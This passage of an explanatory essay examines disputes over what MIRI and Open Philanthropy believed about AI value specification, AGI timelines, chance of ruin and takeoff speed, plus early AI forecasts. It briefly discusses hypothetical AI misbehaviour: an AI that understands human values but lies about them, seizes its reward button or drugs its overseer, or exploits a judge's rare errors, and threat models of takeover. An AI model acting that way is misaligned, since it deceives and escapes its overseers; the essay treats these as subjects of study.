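Bensinger's September 2013 essay, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*, also helps MIRI's case less than its title suggests. Barnett points out that the AI in it cares a great deal about the goals its programmers wrote, but doesn't care that they meant something else. Bensinger mostly agreed with this reading and said he had written the essay before joining MIRI, when he was new to the subject. He now thinks some of its points are false or confusingly put.

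The passages in dispute can be summarised like this:

| Text | Will an advanced AI understand people? | Is it hard to state human values? | Is it hard to make an AI pursue them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's essay, 2007 | the pump understands nothing | yes | a safe genie must share the user's values |
| Bensinger's essay, 2013 | yes | yes | it pursues the goals as written |
| Yudkowsky's talk, 2016 | yes | yes | it protects the goals it was given |
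| Soares's value learning paper | yes | yes | yes |
| MIRI's agenda, 2017 version | yes | yes, by hand | yes |
| Soares's talk, 2017 | not addressed | yes | yes |
| Arbital entries | yes | yes | not addressed |

### The replies from MIRI

Yudkowsky answered that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict something as simple as what a human would approve of. He considers getting an AI to make accurate predictions straightforward in theory, but shaping its preferences hard. Because human values are complicated, he argues, putting them into an AI's preferences is harder than putting in a single yes-or-no fact. An AI that merely predicts human judgements has the information about those values in its predictions, but that information needs to be in its preferences.

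He compared GPT-4's moral judgement to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. Such a machine would need good bearings, but better ones shouldn't make anyone more hopeful about building it.

A reader later illustrated the same point with meat grown from cultured cells. Suppose someone needs cells with about 500 specific genetic changes, and a colleague gives them a program that scores any genome for suitability. They now know what to aim for, and can describe it briefly as "whatever this program scores highly", but they still can't edit the cells.

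Barnett thought that a short description of the target helps more than this suggests. The complexity of human values would be a large part of the difficulty if developers had to build those values into an AI piece by piece. But if they already have a program that scores outcomes, they only have to make the AI care about that program's output, which is much simpler to specify. He asked why Yudkowsky had stressed complexity at all if a simpler target didn't help much.

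One answer is that an AI is less likely to acquire complicated values by chance. If writing down a set of goals takes 100 bits, there are 2^100 possible strings of that length, or about 10^30, and an AI that acquired its goals at random would almost certainly get the wrong ones. But another commenter pointed out that a chance of one in 10^30 is already hopeless, so making the values more complicated hardly matters. Complexity makes a practical difference only if developers have enough control over an AI's goals to instil a simple goal but not a complicated one. In that case a short pointer to human values might be very useful, provided that it pointed to the right thing.

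Yudkowsky doubted the last part. He replied in 2024 that a scoring function has to exist physically somewhere, for example as a person pressing a reward button, and that an AI that investigates what "really" controls the button may find that drugging the person or seizing the button works just as well. Barnett was more optimistic that developers could prevent this, because judging an AI's work tends to be easier than doing it and developers could use other programs to help check it.

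Soares reread the abstract of his paper and said it supported his sense that this was a misunderstanding and not hindsight bias on his part. He wrote that the hard part of specifying human values is finding concepts that remain good when a powerful AI optimises for them as strongly as it can, while knowing to call an ambulance for a woman in labour is the easy part.

Ordinary good judgement may not be enough when an AI searches through many plans. Suppose a judge makes a serious mistake about only one plan in a million. Someone who asks about ten plans will probably never notice. An AI that searches through a billion plans will find about a thousand that the judge wrongly approves, and if some of those also get the highest scores, the AI will choose one of them. The outcome pump searches in this way, and the AI in Yudkowsky's 2016 story behaves well until it becomes smart enough to find the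 bad plans. So this stricter standard also appears in MIRI's writing from before GPT-3.

Barnett replied that the stricter standard was unreasonable and didn't match what MIRI's writers had implied. The 2007 essay refers to the judgements "you would make", which an ordinary person's brain already contains. Yudkowsky had also proposed that an AI should ideally follow humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*, roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he wrongly believes it contains a diamond, so handing him box A doesn't help him. But Barnett thought this was an ideal rather than a minimum for survival, and he cited a later post in which Yudkowsky said he would settle for an AI that almost certainly didn't kill everyone.

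Bensinger gave the most detailed reply. He said that readers who suspected Yudkowsky and Soares of revising history would find old quotations more convincing than the two men's own insistence on what they used to believe. He also argued that an AI would probably come to understand human values more easily than it would come to care about them, because false beliefs hurt its performance in a way that wrong goals don't. Someone who reasons badly about psychology is likely to reason badly about chemistry too, but an AI that doesn't value human welfare can be just as good at astrophysics.

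He also wondered what GPT-4 added, given that an AI could already ask a person for a moral judgement. Barnett thought having the function in a computer was considerably more valuable. Other commenters gave practical reasons, including that a model can answer far more questions than a person and take in much more of the relevant context.

After Barnett explained the difference between specification and understanding, Bensinger said he didn't think MIRI had ever considered an explicit function of this kind an important part of the alignment problem. In an earlier comment, he had recalled that MIRI settled on the term "value specification" in 2014 for whatever would remain once someone could get an AI to reliably maximise diamonds, and he called this a "smallish but nontrivial part" of alignment. The two statements are consistent if a function that judges as well as an ordinary person is only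 a minor part of value specification. The Arbital entry's phrase "the central problem" makes it harder to accept that the function is so minor, though the phrase refers to the central problem of value identification, not of alignment as a whole.

### The note on the 2007 essay

In May 2024 Yudkowsky put a note at the top of *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* saying that people were misrepresenting the essay as proof that he and MIRI had expected superintelligences to have trouble understanding or predicting human values. He says the essay's example is "not about an Artificial Intelligence literally at all" and that its point is the algorithmic complexity of human values. He adds that this complexity matters in a larger argument because it affects how much has to go into what an AI wants.

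Barnett wasn't sure whether the note was aimed at him. He replied that he had never read MIRI as making the understanding claim, and that he was criticising the larger argument in which people had used the essay, not the essay's literal point. He described the story as a clear example of what researchers now call *outer alignment*, the problem of giving an AI the right objective. (*Inner alignment* is the problem of getting it to adopt that objective.) Yudkowsky rejected the description as anachronistic, saying that someone else had invented those terms years after he wrote the essay and that he doesn't divide the problem that way.

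Yudkowsky is right about the dates, but he had recently been less strict about how the essay was described. On 27 September 2023, a week before Barnett's post, an animated version came out as the introduction to a video series on outer alignment. Yudkowsky had approved the changes to the text. He may not have approved the "outer alignment" label, but people on good terms with him evidently read the essay much as Barnett did.

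One reader went further and accused Yudkowsky of "implausibly denying" that the essay is a parable about AI. This seems unfair, because in the note Yudkowsky denies only that the example is literally about an AI, which it isn't. He then explains where the point belongs in an argument about AI. The essay does invite readers to think of machines, since it compares the user's growing list of exceptions to a badly designed arithmetic program and to a chess program with a separate instruction for every position, but nothing in the note contradicts this.

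The same reader suspected that people overestimate how well they remember what Yudkowsky wrote more than ten years earlier, and argued that someone who read the essays in 2024 would know their contents better than someone who read them in 2008. That is probably true of the wording but less clearly true of the meaning, because a reader in 2024 has used GPT-4 and may read an old story about a machine without common sense as a prediction that machines would lack it. In 2007 no machine had much common sense, so a writer could use a machine without it as an illustration and not be predicting anything.

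Yudkowsky at least added the note properly. He signed and dated it and left the story below it, so nobody will mistake it for part of the 2007 essay. A reader might have made that mistake with the paragraph on coronaviruses in Cummings's blog post.

Barnett later wrote in LessWrong's annual review of older posts that he stood by his post but had worded it carelessly. He now said his target was a common belief among people who thought about AI safety around 2015, particularly on LessWrong. That claim differs from one about three named people at MIRI, and quotations from those three can't settle it. In January 2025 someone asked in another LessWrong post whether the "hidden complexity of wishes problem" was solved, and writers on the site were still linking to the essay in May 2026.

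### What the archive settles

Years before GPT-4, MIRI's writers said in print that a sufficiently advanced AI would understand what people want. This settles the claim about understanding as far as superintelligence is concerned. Nobody in the exchange produced a text from 1996, so the earliest part of Yudkowsky's account cannot be checked against the evidence they gave.

MIRI's expectations of weaker systems are a separate matter. In 2010 a LessWrong user wrote that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Yudkowsky replied "Well said" and hoped to remember the line. Barnett cites this as a sign that Yudkowsky expected language ability to arrive late, and Bensinger has acknowledged that neither he nor Yudkowsky predicted that GPT-3 or GPT-4 would arrive so early. But the user was arguing about how quickly AI would advance after learning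 English, which is part of the dispute over takeoff. Yudkowsky could also have expected language ability to arrive late without thinking that its absence was the main obstacle to alignment.

The texts show that MIRI's writers called specification hard, so it is wrong to say they thought the only difficulty was making an AI care. It isn't clear that any of the three said exactly that, though Soares came closest. He recalled people arguing that of course an AI could read Wikipedia and work out what humans value, "but the hard bit is in making it care". His account is a partial match because it is accurate about understanding but leaves out specification, which he had discussed at length in 2017.

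The archive doesn't show how much of the difficulty MIRI assigned to each part. Soares said in 2023 that he had "long" considered pointing an AI at anything at all to be most of the alignment problem, and he put choosing a good target at less than a fifth. In the 2017 talk he mentioned learning values and connecting them to the AI's actions in the same sentence, without ranking them. Nobody in the exchange cited a text from before GPT-3 that gives proportions, so these quotations can't confirm his recollection of the emphasis, though it may be accurate.

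Soares gave a plausible reason why old texts might mislead readers about MIRI's priorities. To persuade people that there was an alignment problem at all, he said, he usually began with the fragility of human values, because most audiences found that easiest to follow. If so, counting how often MIRI mentioned it would overstate how important he thought it was. Bensinger similarly said that in retrospect MIRI should have been more explicit about inner alignment. MIRI's choice of research offers some independent support for Soares's account. According to Bensinger, it mostly studied how to make AI systems understandable and possible to aim, and did little on language or machine ethics.

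The changing vocabulary makes the archive harder to search. Bensinger found no mention of "value identification" on MIRI's website, and the Arbital entry with that title was only three sentences long. But MIRI had discussed closely related problems as "value specification" and "value learning". Bensinger thought Bostrom's term "value loading" might have been better than either. Soares hadn't chosen the name "value learning" and thought he might have used it for a different problem than its inventor meant. A fair search would have to cover all these terms, and the searcher would have to work out what each writer meant by them.

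More fundamentally, there may be no clear answer to whether a writer in 2007 had in mind writing down the right values or making an AI care about them. In much of MIRI's early writing, programmers give an AI a *utility function*, a rule that scores every outcome, and the AI maximises it. Writing the right rule is then almost the same as making the AI care about the right things. With a system like GPT-4 the two are separate, because developers can have a good description of what they want and still fail to train a model that pursues it. By 2017 Soares was drawing separate arrows for them, so the question makes more sense for his talk than for Yudkowsky's essay.

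Barnett has also said that he added a paragraph to his post after the first replies, explaining that an AI might understand human values but lie about them. That paragraph is now central to his argument. The version that Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger answered made the distinction more briefly, so their replies look more careless today than they were. Barnett also seems to have changed his definition of value identification. When he quoted his post in reply to Yudkowsky, the term meant specifying a function that reflects human values "with high fidelity". The post now adds that it must be possible to optimise the function safely. The new definition is much closer to the standard Soares was defending, and it is far less obvious that GPT-4 came near to meeting it.

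Yudkowsky wished that all the old conversations were "archived to a common place" so he could search them and show people how often he had distinguished prediction from preference. Such an archive would probably include many more examples, and might also include a remark about how the difficulty was divided. Soares recalled several statements by Yudkowsky that would have helped, but hadn't looked them up. Still, most of the disagreement was about passages everyone could already read.

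The exchange produced one testable forecast. Barnett asked what moral reasoning humans could do that AI models still wouldn't manage by, say, 2028. Soares answered, though he thought the question was only loosely related to their disagreement. He didn't expect one of the coming models, if trained only on text from before 1991 and asked what superintelligent machines should do, to come up with anything like coherent extrapolated volition.

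## Disputed recollections of what groups believed about timelines and takeoff

Most of the evidence in the dispute about value specification was in public texts. A claim about what a whole organisation believed is harder to test, because colleagues disagree and much of what they say to each other is private. In December 2025 Yudkowsky made such a claim about Open Philanthropy in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* and asked people to prove him wrong. He explains that people had often asked him in private what he thought of effective altruism, and that he felt guilty about answering when nobody could reply.

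### What Yudkowsky remembered

Yudkowsky believed that Open Philanthropy and effective altruists in Oxford had expected AGI too late and had thought it too unlikely to kill everyone. By his account, their median estimate for AGI was more than 30 years away, and they gave "utter ruin" less than a 10% chance. He said these views controlled funding until ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

His two examples were Cotra's 2020 report, with its median of about 30 years, and Joe Carlsmith's report on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk, which put the danger at about 5%. Carlsmith had broken the catastrophe into six conditions and multiplied their probabilities, which Yudkowsky calls the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". Yudkowsky worries that a list of plausible-looking steps can make almost anything seem unlikely. For example, six steps with a 60% chance each have a combined probability of less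 than 5%.

Yudkowsky recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that the two reports were representative, and that MIRI should expect funding decisions to rest on roughly those views. He also recalled that leaders who disagreed with Cotra mostly expected AI later than she did.

He said in advance what would change his mind. He wanted evidence from before ChatGPT that people with shorter timelines or higher estimates of ruin had controlled substantial funding, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind such views. He would not count internal debate, forum posts by mid-level staff, or public statements that AGI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. He compared such statements to a man in an expensive suit on a sinking steamship announcing a 10% chance of sinking within a week while somebody else tries to get the passengers into lifeboats.

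The last condition excludes some of the best dated evidence. Nobody disputes that Open Philanthropy gave such a figure. Whether it made people more or less worried depends on what they would otherwise have thought. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who used to work at MIRI, replied that the man in the suit was also one of the main people preparing for the ship to sink early.

### The published medians

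Yudkowsky's account of AI timelines in 2020 is right. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), Cotra's report gave transformative AI a 10% chance by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra recalled her median as about 2050, which matches 2052 after rounding. She added that this was near her overall view at the time, though her probabilities "bounced around quite a lot".

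He describes Cotra's forecast as a median for AGI, which is slightly imprecise. In 2021 she explained on AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* that she had estimated when somebody could afford the computation to train a transformative model, and had used that date as a proxy for when transformative AI would arrive. She said it might arrive sooner or later. One participant in the 2025 discussion still had a median of about 2045 for transformative AI as Cotra defined it.

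Karnofsky, who oversaw Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022, answered Yudkowsky by quoting one of his own old posts. *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (Karnofsky, 2021) gave transformative AI a 50% chance by 2060 and at least a 10% chance by 2036. He gave much the same figures that year in *Where AI forecasting stands today*, on Cold Takes, and said they drew on technical reports, many from Open Philanthropy. His median was later than Cotra's, so Yudkowsky seems to have remembered correctly which way the leadership leaned.

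Karnofsky said the 2021 post also described his view "broadly for several years before that". In his 2016 post on transformative AI, he gave at least a 10% chance of it within 20 years, which supports his claim for the 10% figure. He cited no text from before 2021 that states his median.

He also wrote in 2025 that "a 10-50% chance of AGI by 2036" had felt like plenty to motivate urgent action. In his 2021 post, however, he gave his own estimate as "at least 10%", and 50% was the highest estimate he could sympathise with from someone else. "At least 10%" allows for a higher number, but the 2025 wording makes his earlier view sound more worried about the near future than the 2021 post does.

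In November 2021 Karnofsky defended his figures against Kokotajlo, who thought AI would probably bring about a point of no return by 2036. Karnofsky asked why the same reasoning wouldn't have predicted transformative AI within 15 years in 1970 or 1990. Kokotajlo replied that the way to settle it would be to wipe his memory, send him back to 2006 and see whether he was just as bullish. Karnofsky now thinks Kokotajlo was more correct in that exchange.

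In the same 2021 exchange, Kokotajlo mentioned that he had held "20-30 year timelines" until about two years earlier. The AI Futures Project's history lists his median in 2018 as 2070, which was 52 years away. The 2021 remark is also a recollection, but he made it much closer to 2018, and it is another reason to think 2070 is too late.

Yudkowsky's account fits 2020 better than the months before ChatGPT's release. On 3 August 2022, Stein-Perlman reported on the EA Forum that Cotra's median was now 18 years away (*Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*, 2022). Yudkowsky could answer that Cotra had called these her personal timelines, so Open Philanthropy hadn't put its reputation behind them.

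The evidence is worse for his claim about Oxford. In a comment on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, the philosopher Toby Ord reported that he had run an exercise on timelines in 2017 with staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It produced eight medians, and their median was 2034, only 17 years away. The original answers would be better evidence than Ord's summary, but he at least reported numbers rather than an impression. Another commenter found a 2017 report for Finland's foreign ministry, produced with the institute's cooperation, that cited a survey in which the median expert gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2040. That is weaker evidence, since people can cite a survey without agreeing with it.

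The verdict on Oxford also depends on who counts as Oxford. When somebody asked who "Oxford EA" was, the reply was that it meant people like the philosopher Will MacAskill. Another participant would have included Ord but not Bostrom, who had been further from the movement. A critic who excluded the institute's staff could dismiss the 2034 figure almost entirely.

### The chance of ruin

Carlsmith's 5% was an estimate of existential catastrophe by 2070, so it factored in the chance that nobody would build sufficiently powerful AI by then. He released the draft in April 2021 and added a note in May 2022 that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. That put Carlsmith, one of Yudkowsky's two examples, on the other side of Yudkowsky's own threshold six months before ChatGPT was released.

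Another participant quoted Karnofsky as saying that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover "under 10% or over 90%". The quotation came from *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, posted on Cold Takes on 15 December 2022, so it seemed to have missed Yudkowsky's deadline by about two weeks. Others then noticed that Karnofsky was quoting his own post from 29 August, *How might we align transformative AI if it’s developed very soon?* (Karnofsky, 2022).

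Yudkowsky still didn't find it helpful, partly because a "takeover" might include good outcomes. Habryka thought Karnofsky had meant something catastrophic, and Karnofsky said Habryka had described his past view correctly. The statement isn't an estimate, but someone who rejects every figure below 10% is very unlikely to have held a figure that low.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher whose former lab had received Open Philanthropy money, largely agreed with Yudkowsky about the organisation's views in 2020. If he had to ascribe beliefs to it, he would say a median timeline of about 30 years and a 10% chance of ruin, though this threw away "tons of detail". But Shlegeris said that most of the staff working on AI risk grants had put the chance of takeover higher than Carlsmith did, and that he had found Carlsmith's low figure silly at the time.

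### What the grants assumed

Yudkowsky was mainly interested in which beliefs determined funding, and a median timeline can be a poor guide to that. Suppose a funder thinks AI has a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, and that a grant made now would do twenty times as much good in that case as it would if AI came later. The early case contributes 0.1 × 20 = 2 units of expected benefit, and the late case contributes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. More than two thirds of the expected benefit comes from a case the funder considers unlikely.

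Shah and Shlegeris both said that Open Philanthropy had reasoned roughly like this. Shlegeris thought that most of its AI safety funding had targeted scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risk than Yudkowsky described. He admitted that he had given evidence for only some of this, but he did have one good source, a May 2016 post in which Karnofsky wrote that his belief in at least a 10% chance within 20 years was important to prioritising AI risk as highly as Open Philanthropy planned to. Karnofsky based the figure largely on "undocumented conversations", so nobody can now reconstruct how he arrived at it.

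In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen published an email from Karnofsky on his blog Marginal Revolution, under the title *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI*. Karnofsky wrote that it could be "very bad news" if people like Cowen went on treating transformative AI as a remote possibility until it was obviously upon them. He compared the situation to early January 2020, just before the pandemic. The email is public advocacy from before ChatGPT, but it doesn't meet Yudkowsky's condition, because someone whose median forecast was 2060 could have sent it without inconsistency.

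The report on takeoff speeds that came out two months after ChatGPT is a harder case. The contributor who dated its spreadsheet model to December 2021 also said that Davidson spent the next year adding features, collecting feedback and checking the results, and that the report was nearly final well before ChatGPT. Shah pointed out that a cynic would have to believe that a "big broken org" had noticed the change in mood, revised its strategy, told its staff and polished a suppressed report within two months. His argument makes suppression unlikely, but it doesn't show that the model influenced any grants before it was published.

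Karnofsky offered a different defence, that good decisions don't require good forecasts. He said he had spent significant time between 2016 and 2022 asking what Open Philanthropy should do if it had ten, five or three years. He also thought that following the people with the shortest timelines would often have led to worse decisions, because many of them wanted less policy work and more money spent quickly. Any planning documents he kept from those years would be the best evidence anyone has mentioned.

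### Why an institution's belief is harder to check

A person can misremember a median, but there is usually some number that they had in mind. An organisation may never have had one. Shlegeris said for this reason that nobody could talk coherently about what "Open Phil believed". The phrase has several reasonable meanings, and they give different answers:

| What Open Philanthropy's view could mean | Evidence from before ChatGPT | What it shows |
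|---|---|---|
| The forecast in its best-known report | Cotra's report, 2020 | 50% by about 2050 |
| The view of the person in charge | Karnofsky's post, November 2021 | 50% by 2060 |
| The later view of the report's author | Stein-Perlman's notice, August 2022 | 50% by 2040 |
| The views of its staff | later recollections only | many medians under 30 years, according to Shlegeris |
| The possibility that justified its spending | Karnofsky's post, May 2016 | at least 10% within 20 years |

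Outsiders' recollections can also differ because they spoke to different employees. Yudkowsky remembers staff telling him which views would determine MIRI's chances of funding. Shah remembers someone at Open Philanthropy declining to tell him what they believed about a question, because they didn't want grantees to adapt to their opinions. Both may be right, since employees of the same organisation can differ in how openly they share its views. But neither conversation shows what the rest of the staff would have said.

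Even financial records can mislead. One participant searched Open Philanthropy's past grants for the researcher Jacob Steinhardt's name, found nothing likely, and guessed that the organization hadn't paid for a set of AI forecasts he had commissioned. Steinhardt replied that it had, and the participant decided to trust such searches less. Steinhardt guessed that the money had gone directly to Hypermind, the company that collected the forecasts, and not to him.

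Yudkowsky's account partly matches the record. It is accurate about the leading published median in 2020 and the direction in which Karnofsky disagreed. It oversimplifies the views held by 2022 about the chance of ruin, and is probably wrong about timelines at the Future of Humanity Institute. His central claim, about what controlled the funding, can't be checked from public texts alone. Testing it would require Open Philanthropy's internal reasons for a sample of grant decisions, including rejections.

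### Yudkowsky's "I don't know"

One participant thought Yudkowsky's own forecasts might turn out no better than Cotra's. Yudkowsky replied that people do better to say "I don't know" than "a bunch of wrong stuff". He summarised his old reply to Cotra as saying that neither of them knew, that her premises were clearly false, and that if she insisted on a direction, her timelines were too long.

The participant cited two earlier statements against this. One was Yudkowsky's 2017 bet with the economist Bryan Caplan, at even odds, that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030. The other was the December 2022 tweet about children living to see kindergarten. The two seemed to imply a median between 2028 and 2030. But the participant acknowledged that both were partly jokes, and Astral Codex Ten had already described the bet as "not totally" serious.

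The essay that Yudkowsky was summarising is a better test. He wrote there that he considered naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity" and had avoided turning his intuitions into probabilities, but acknowledged that his behaviour seemed to reveal a distribution with a median "well before 2050". He was therefore right to remember that he had refused to give a year and had said Cotra's date was too late. But a median well before 2050 is a much more definite view than "I don't know" suggests.

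This is a fairly close but partial match. His summary keeps the direction but leaves out the date. It would be unfair to infer a median of 2029 from a bet and a tweet when he had given a vaguer answer in a serious essay. In a 2021 discussion with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, he also said that his model didn't rule out the world starting to end in 2025, which a very uncertain person with fairly short timelines might say.

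Karnofsky found Yudkowsky's vague statements hard to interpret, and he knew of very few people who had contradicted his own 2021 figures with comparably specific ones that now look better. If a forecaster never gave a specific number, critics can't check his memory of the forecast against it.

### The Olympiad figure

Yudkowsky suspected that researchers funded by Open Philanthropy had learned to tell it what it wanted to hear. As an example, he said that a funder could hire supposed *superforecasters*, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, and get back a "1% probability on AI IMO gold by 2025". AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, in July 2025.

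Somebody asked where the 1% came from, and Yudkowsky gave no source in the discussion. The person assumed he meant the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, and checked the institute's report. The superforecasters' 5th percentile for an AI winning gold was 2025, which means they gave it about a 5% chance by then, several times the 1% Yudkowsky remembered.

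A percentile stated as a year is imprecise. If the forecasters meant the end of 2025, the chance they gave to gold at that July's contest could have been a few points lower than the percentile suggests. If this was the forecast he meant, his figure is probably slightly off. The error helps his argument, since 1% sounds much more foolish than 5%.

Whether the superforecasters said 1% or 5% affects whether Open Philanthropy appears closer to them or to Yudkowsky. Christiano had given AI an 8% chance of gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky had given it 16%. One participant took Christiano's figure as a guess at Open Philanthropy's view and calculated that, in log-odds, it was about three quarters of the way from the superforecasters' 1% to Yudkowsky's 16%. If the superforecasters said 5%, it was only about 39% of the way, and Open Philanthropy looks closer to them than to Yudkowsky.

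The superforecasters' predictions still look poor after the number is corrected. In 2022 they expected the largest AI training run to cost $35 million in 2024 and $300 million in 2050, whereas Cotra's report had predicted billion-dollar runs by 2025. But these low forecasts also count against Yudkowsky's explanation, because forecasters trying to please Open Philanthropy would have predicted faster progress.

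Yudkowsky answered that Open Philanthropy might have wanted disagreement in the direction of longer timelines, though he conceded that the superforecasters might simply have delivered "an honest terrible report". He said a contest Open Philanthropy held for essays challenging its views had given all the prize money to those arguing for longer timelines. According to one reply, Open Philanthropy ran the contest only because the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had started it and then collapsed. FTX failed in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, so the prizes are weak evidence about the years he was describing.

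### How fast MIRI expected takeoff to be

The Olympiad came up while Christiano and Yudkowsky were arguing about takeoff, and people now disagree about how fast a takeoff Yudkowsky and MIRI used to expect. In 2025, LessWrong users discussed an old picture of Yudkowsky's that places a village idiot and Einstein close together on a scale of intelligence, with far more room above them. Some thought the picture looked wrong in hindsight, since AI had spent years crossing the human range.

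Shlegeris recalled that, while working at MIRI, he had understood Yudkowsky to mean that within "a few days/weeks/months" AI would go from being almost incapable of intellectual work to being able to overpower humanity. He thought that many of the predictions from people around MIRI made sense only on that assumption.

Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Hanson supports Shlegeris's account of how fast takeoff was expected to be. Yudkowsky predicted a fast, local increase in capability, and explained that "fast" meant "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". Shlegeris's version is slightly slower than this, so he can hardly be exaggerating the speed. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, had used a similar timescale to describe the worry of Bostrom and others. In his example of a "hard takeoff", an AI is as smart as a cow on 1 January, and by 1 February it has proved the Riemann hypothesis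 and started building a ring around the sun.

The debate passage is less clear about where the fast part begins. Yudkowsky wrote that it would happen "at some point in the development of AI" and that the result would be far smarter than anything else around. He didn't say there that the AI would be nearly useless the month before. Alexander's cow example implies something like that, but the example is his, not Yudkowsky's. Shlegeris's account therefore matches the passage on the length of takeoff, but this passage alone isn't enough to check his account of the starting point.

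Other readers thought Yudkowsky's picture was meant to show that intelligence can go very far beyond Einstein, which could be true even if AI took ten years to get from the village idiot to Einstein. One defender thought it was too early to call the picture a mistake. This reader argued that the best language models barely reasoned until December 2024, and that eight months later two systems had won Olympiad gold.

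These readers can be right about the picture while Shlegeris is right about what Yudkowsky expected. A claim about how much room there is above humans doesn't imply a speed, and Yudkowsky stated the speed elsewhere. A defender who says he only meant that the gap was small on a cosmic scale has to explain his phrase "weeks or hours". But a critic can't treat the speed from the debate as part of the picture and then conclude that the picture was wrong.

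It is also unclear how far this was MIRI's view. The debate text is Yudkowsky's, and Shlegeris was describing how he interpreted Yudkowsky. Shlegeris wished that "we had all been clearer at the time" about who was predicting what, which suggests colleagues may not have known whether they agreed. In 2021 Yudkowsky still expected something like "business as usual until the world starts to end sharply", but he gave no number of weeks.

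In the same 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky complained about a kind of hindsight bias in his opponents. He thought people with Hanson's view had been surprised by AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, and said that anyone can "go back afterwards" and find some measure on which progress was smooth. Christiano responded by offering to bet on any near-term question, so that both views would be on record. They struggled to find questions they disagreed on, but the Olympiad was one.

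Recollections of private exchanges with MIRI can be wrong too. A commenter on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* described Facebook conversations with Yudkowsky and Bensinger from around 2016 to 2018. In January 2026 the commenter went back to the old comments, a kind of check that few people in these disputes have made, and found that they had misremembered important details. They then added a warning above their account to treat it as "unreliable memory".

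### Whether early AI was as over-hyped as people remember

Many people in AI remember the field's early researchers as repeatedly promising human-level machines within a decade or two and repeatedly being embarrassed. People use this recollection as a reason to doubt present forecasts. Muehlhauser investigated it for Open Philanthropy in 2016, reading or skimming several histories of AI and tracing many famous predictions to their original sources. The study is now available as Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* Karnofsky relied on its results in 2016 when he argued that past false alarms were not a strong reason to reject his 10% estimate.

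Muehlhauser found that there was indeed hype about AI, which peaked between 1956 and 1973. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would bring an explosion of scientific progress in 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994, give or take ten years. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

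But some of the best-known examples are weaker than people assume. In 1960 Herbert Simon, another founder, wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser notes that Simon then listed jobs in which people would keep a comparative advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with customers face to face. The list softens the prediction only slightly, because people have a comparative advantage in whatever they do least badly relative to machines, even if machines can do everything. Still, Simon seems to have imagined a more ordinary 1980 than the famous sentence suggests.

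The most extreme quotation may not be genuine. In 1970 *Life* magazine reported Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being would exist "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying this at the time and wrote a long rebuttal. The reporter, Brad Darrach, misspelled the name of the robot he was writing about, claimed that it could travel about the moon for months when it could barely get down a corridor, and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

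In an interview published in 1997, Minsky said he had shared the "realism" of his colleague John McCarthy, who thought an intelligent system would take from four to four hundred years. Muehlhauser couldn't find Minsky endorsing that range before 1981, or McCarthy saying anything similar before 1977. Minsky's words from 1967, "within a generation, I am convinced", sound far more confident. Unless he changed his mind between 1967 and 1970, he was probably right that he never said "three to eight years" but wrong about how cautious he had been.

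A survey gives a better idea of what ordinary researchers thought. In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field said when they expected machines with adult human intelligence:

| Expected wait | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% |
| More than 50 years | 42% |

Nearly three quarters of the survey's respondents expected to wait more than 20 years for human-level machines. The survey came late in the period of hype, after some early projects had disappointed people, so opinion in 1960 may have been more optimistic, but nobody seems to have surveyed it then. Most early papers on AI don't discuss when human-level machines would arrive, and Muehlhauser suggests that doubters had less reason than enthusiasts to write about it. If so, even a complete archive of those papers would make the field look more excited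 than it was.

People also tend to lump this period together with the boom of the early 1980s. Muehlhauser concludes that the later excitement was mostly about *expert systems*, programs that imitated specialists at narrow tasks. Coefficient Giving's copy of the study cites only three published predictions of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992. Researchers introduced the phrase "AI winter" in 1984, near the height of the boom, to warn one another against raising expectations too far.

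The surviving predictions also come from a narrow group. Muehlhauser examined 65 forecasts collected by contractors working with MIRI and found that about 70% came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists in the 1990s, or a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. He thought that searchers who moved in other circles might have found quite different forecasts.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the AI research of the 1960s in a 1965 report, and historians disagree about whether he was perceptive or badly misinformed. Muehlhauser had expected to side with Dreyfus's detractors, but after reading the report he thought that Dreyfus had been largely correct and that many later writers had misrepresented him. He guessed that he would have found the argument compelling in 1965, but he couldn't be sure, because he read it already knowing how the next 50 years of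 AI turned out.
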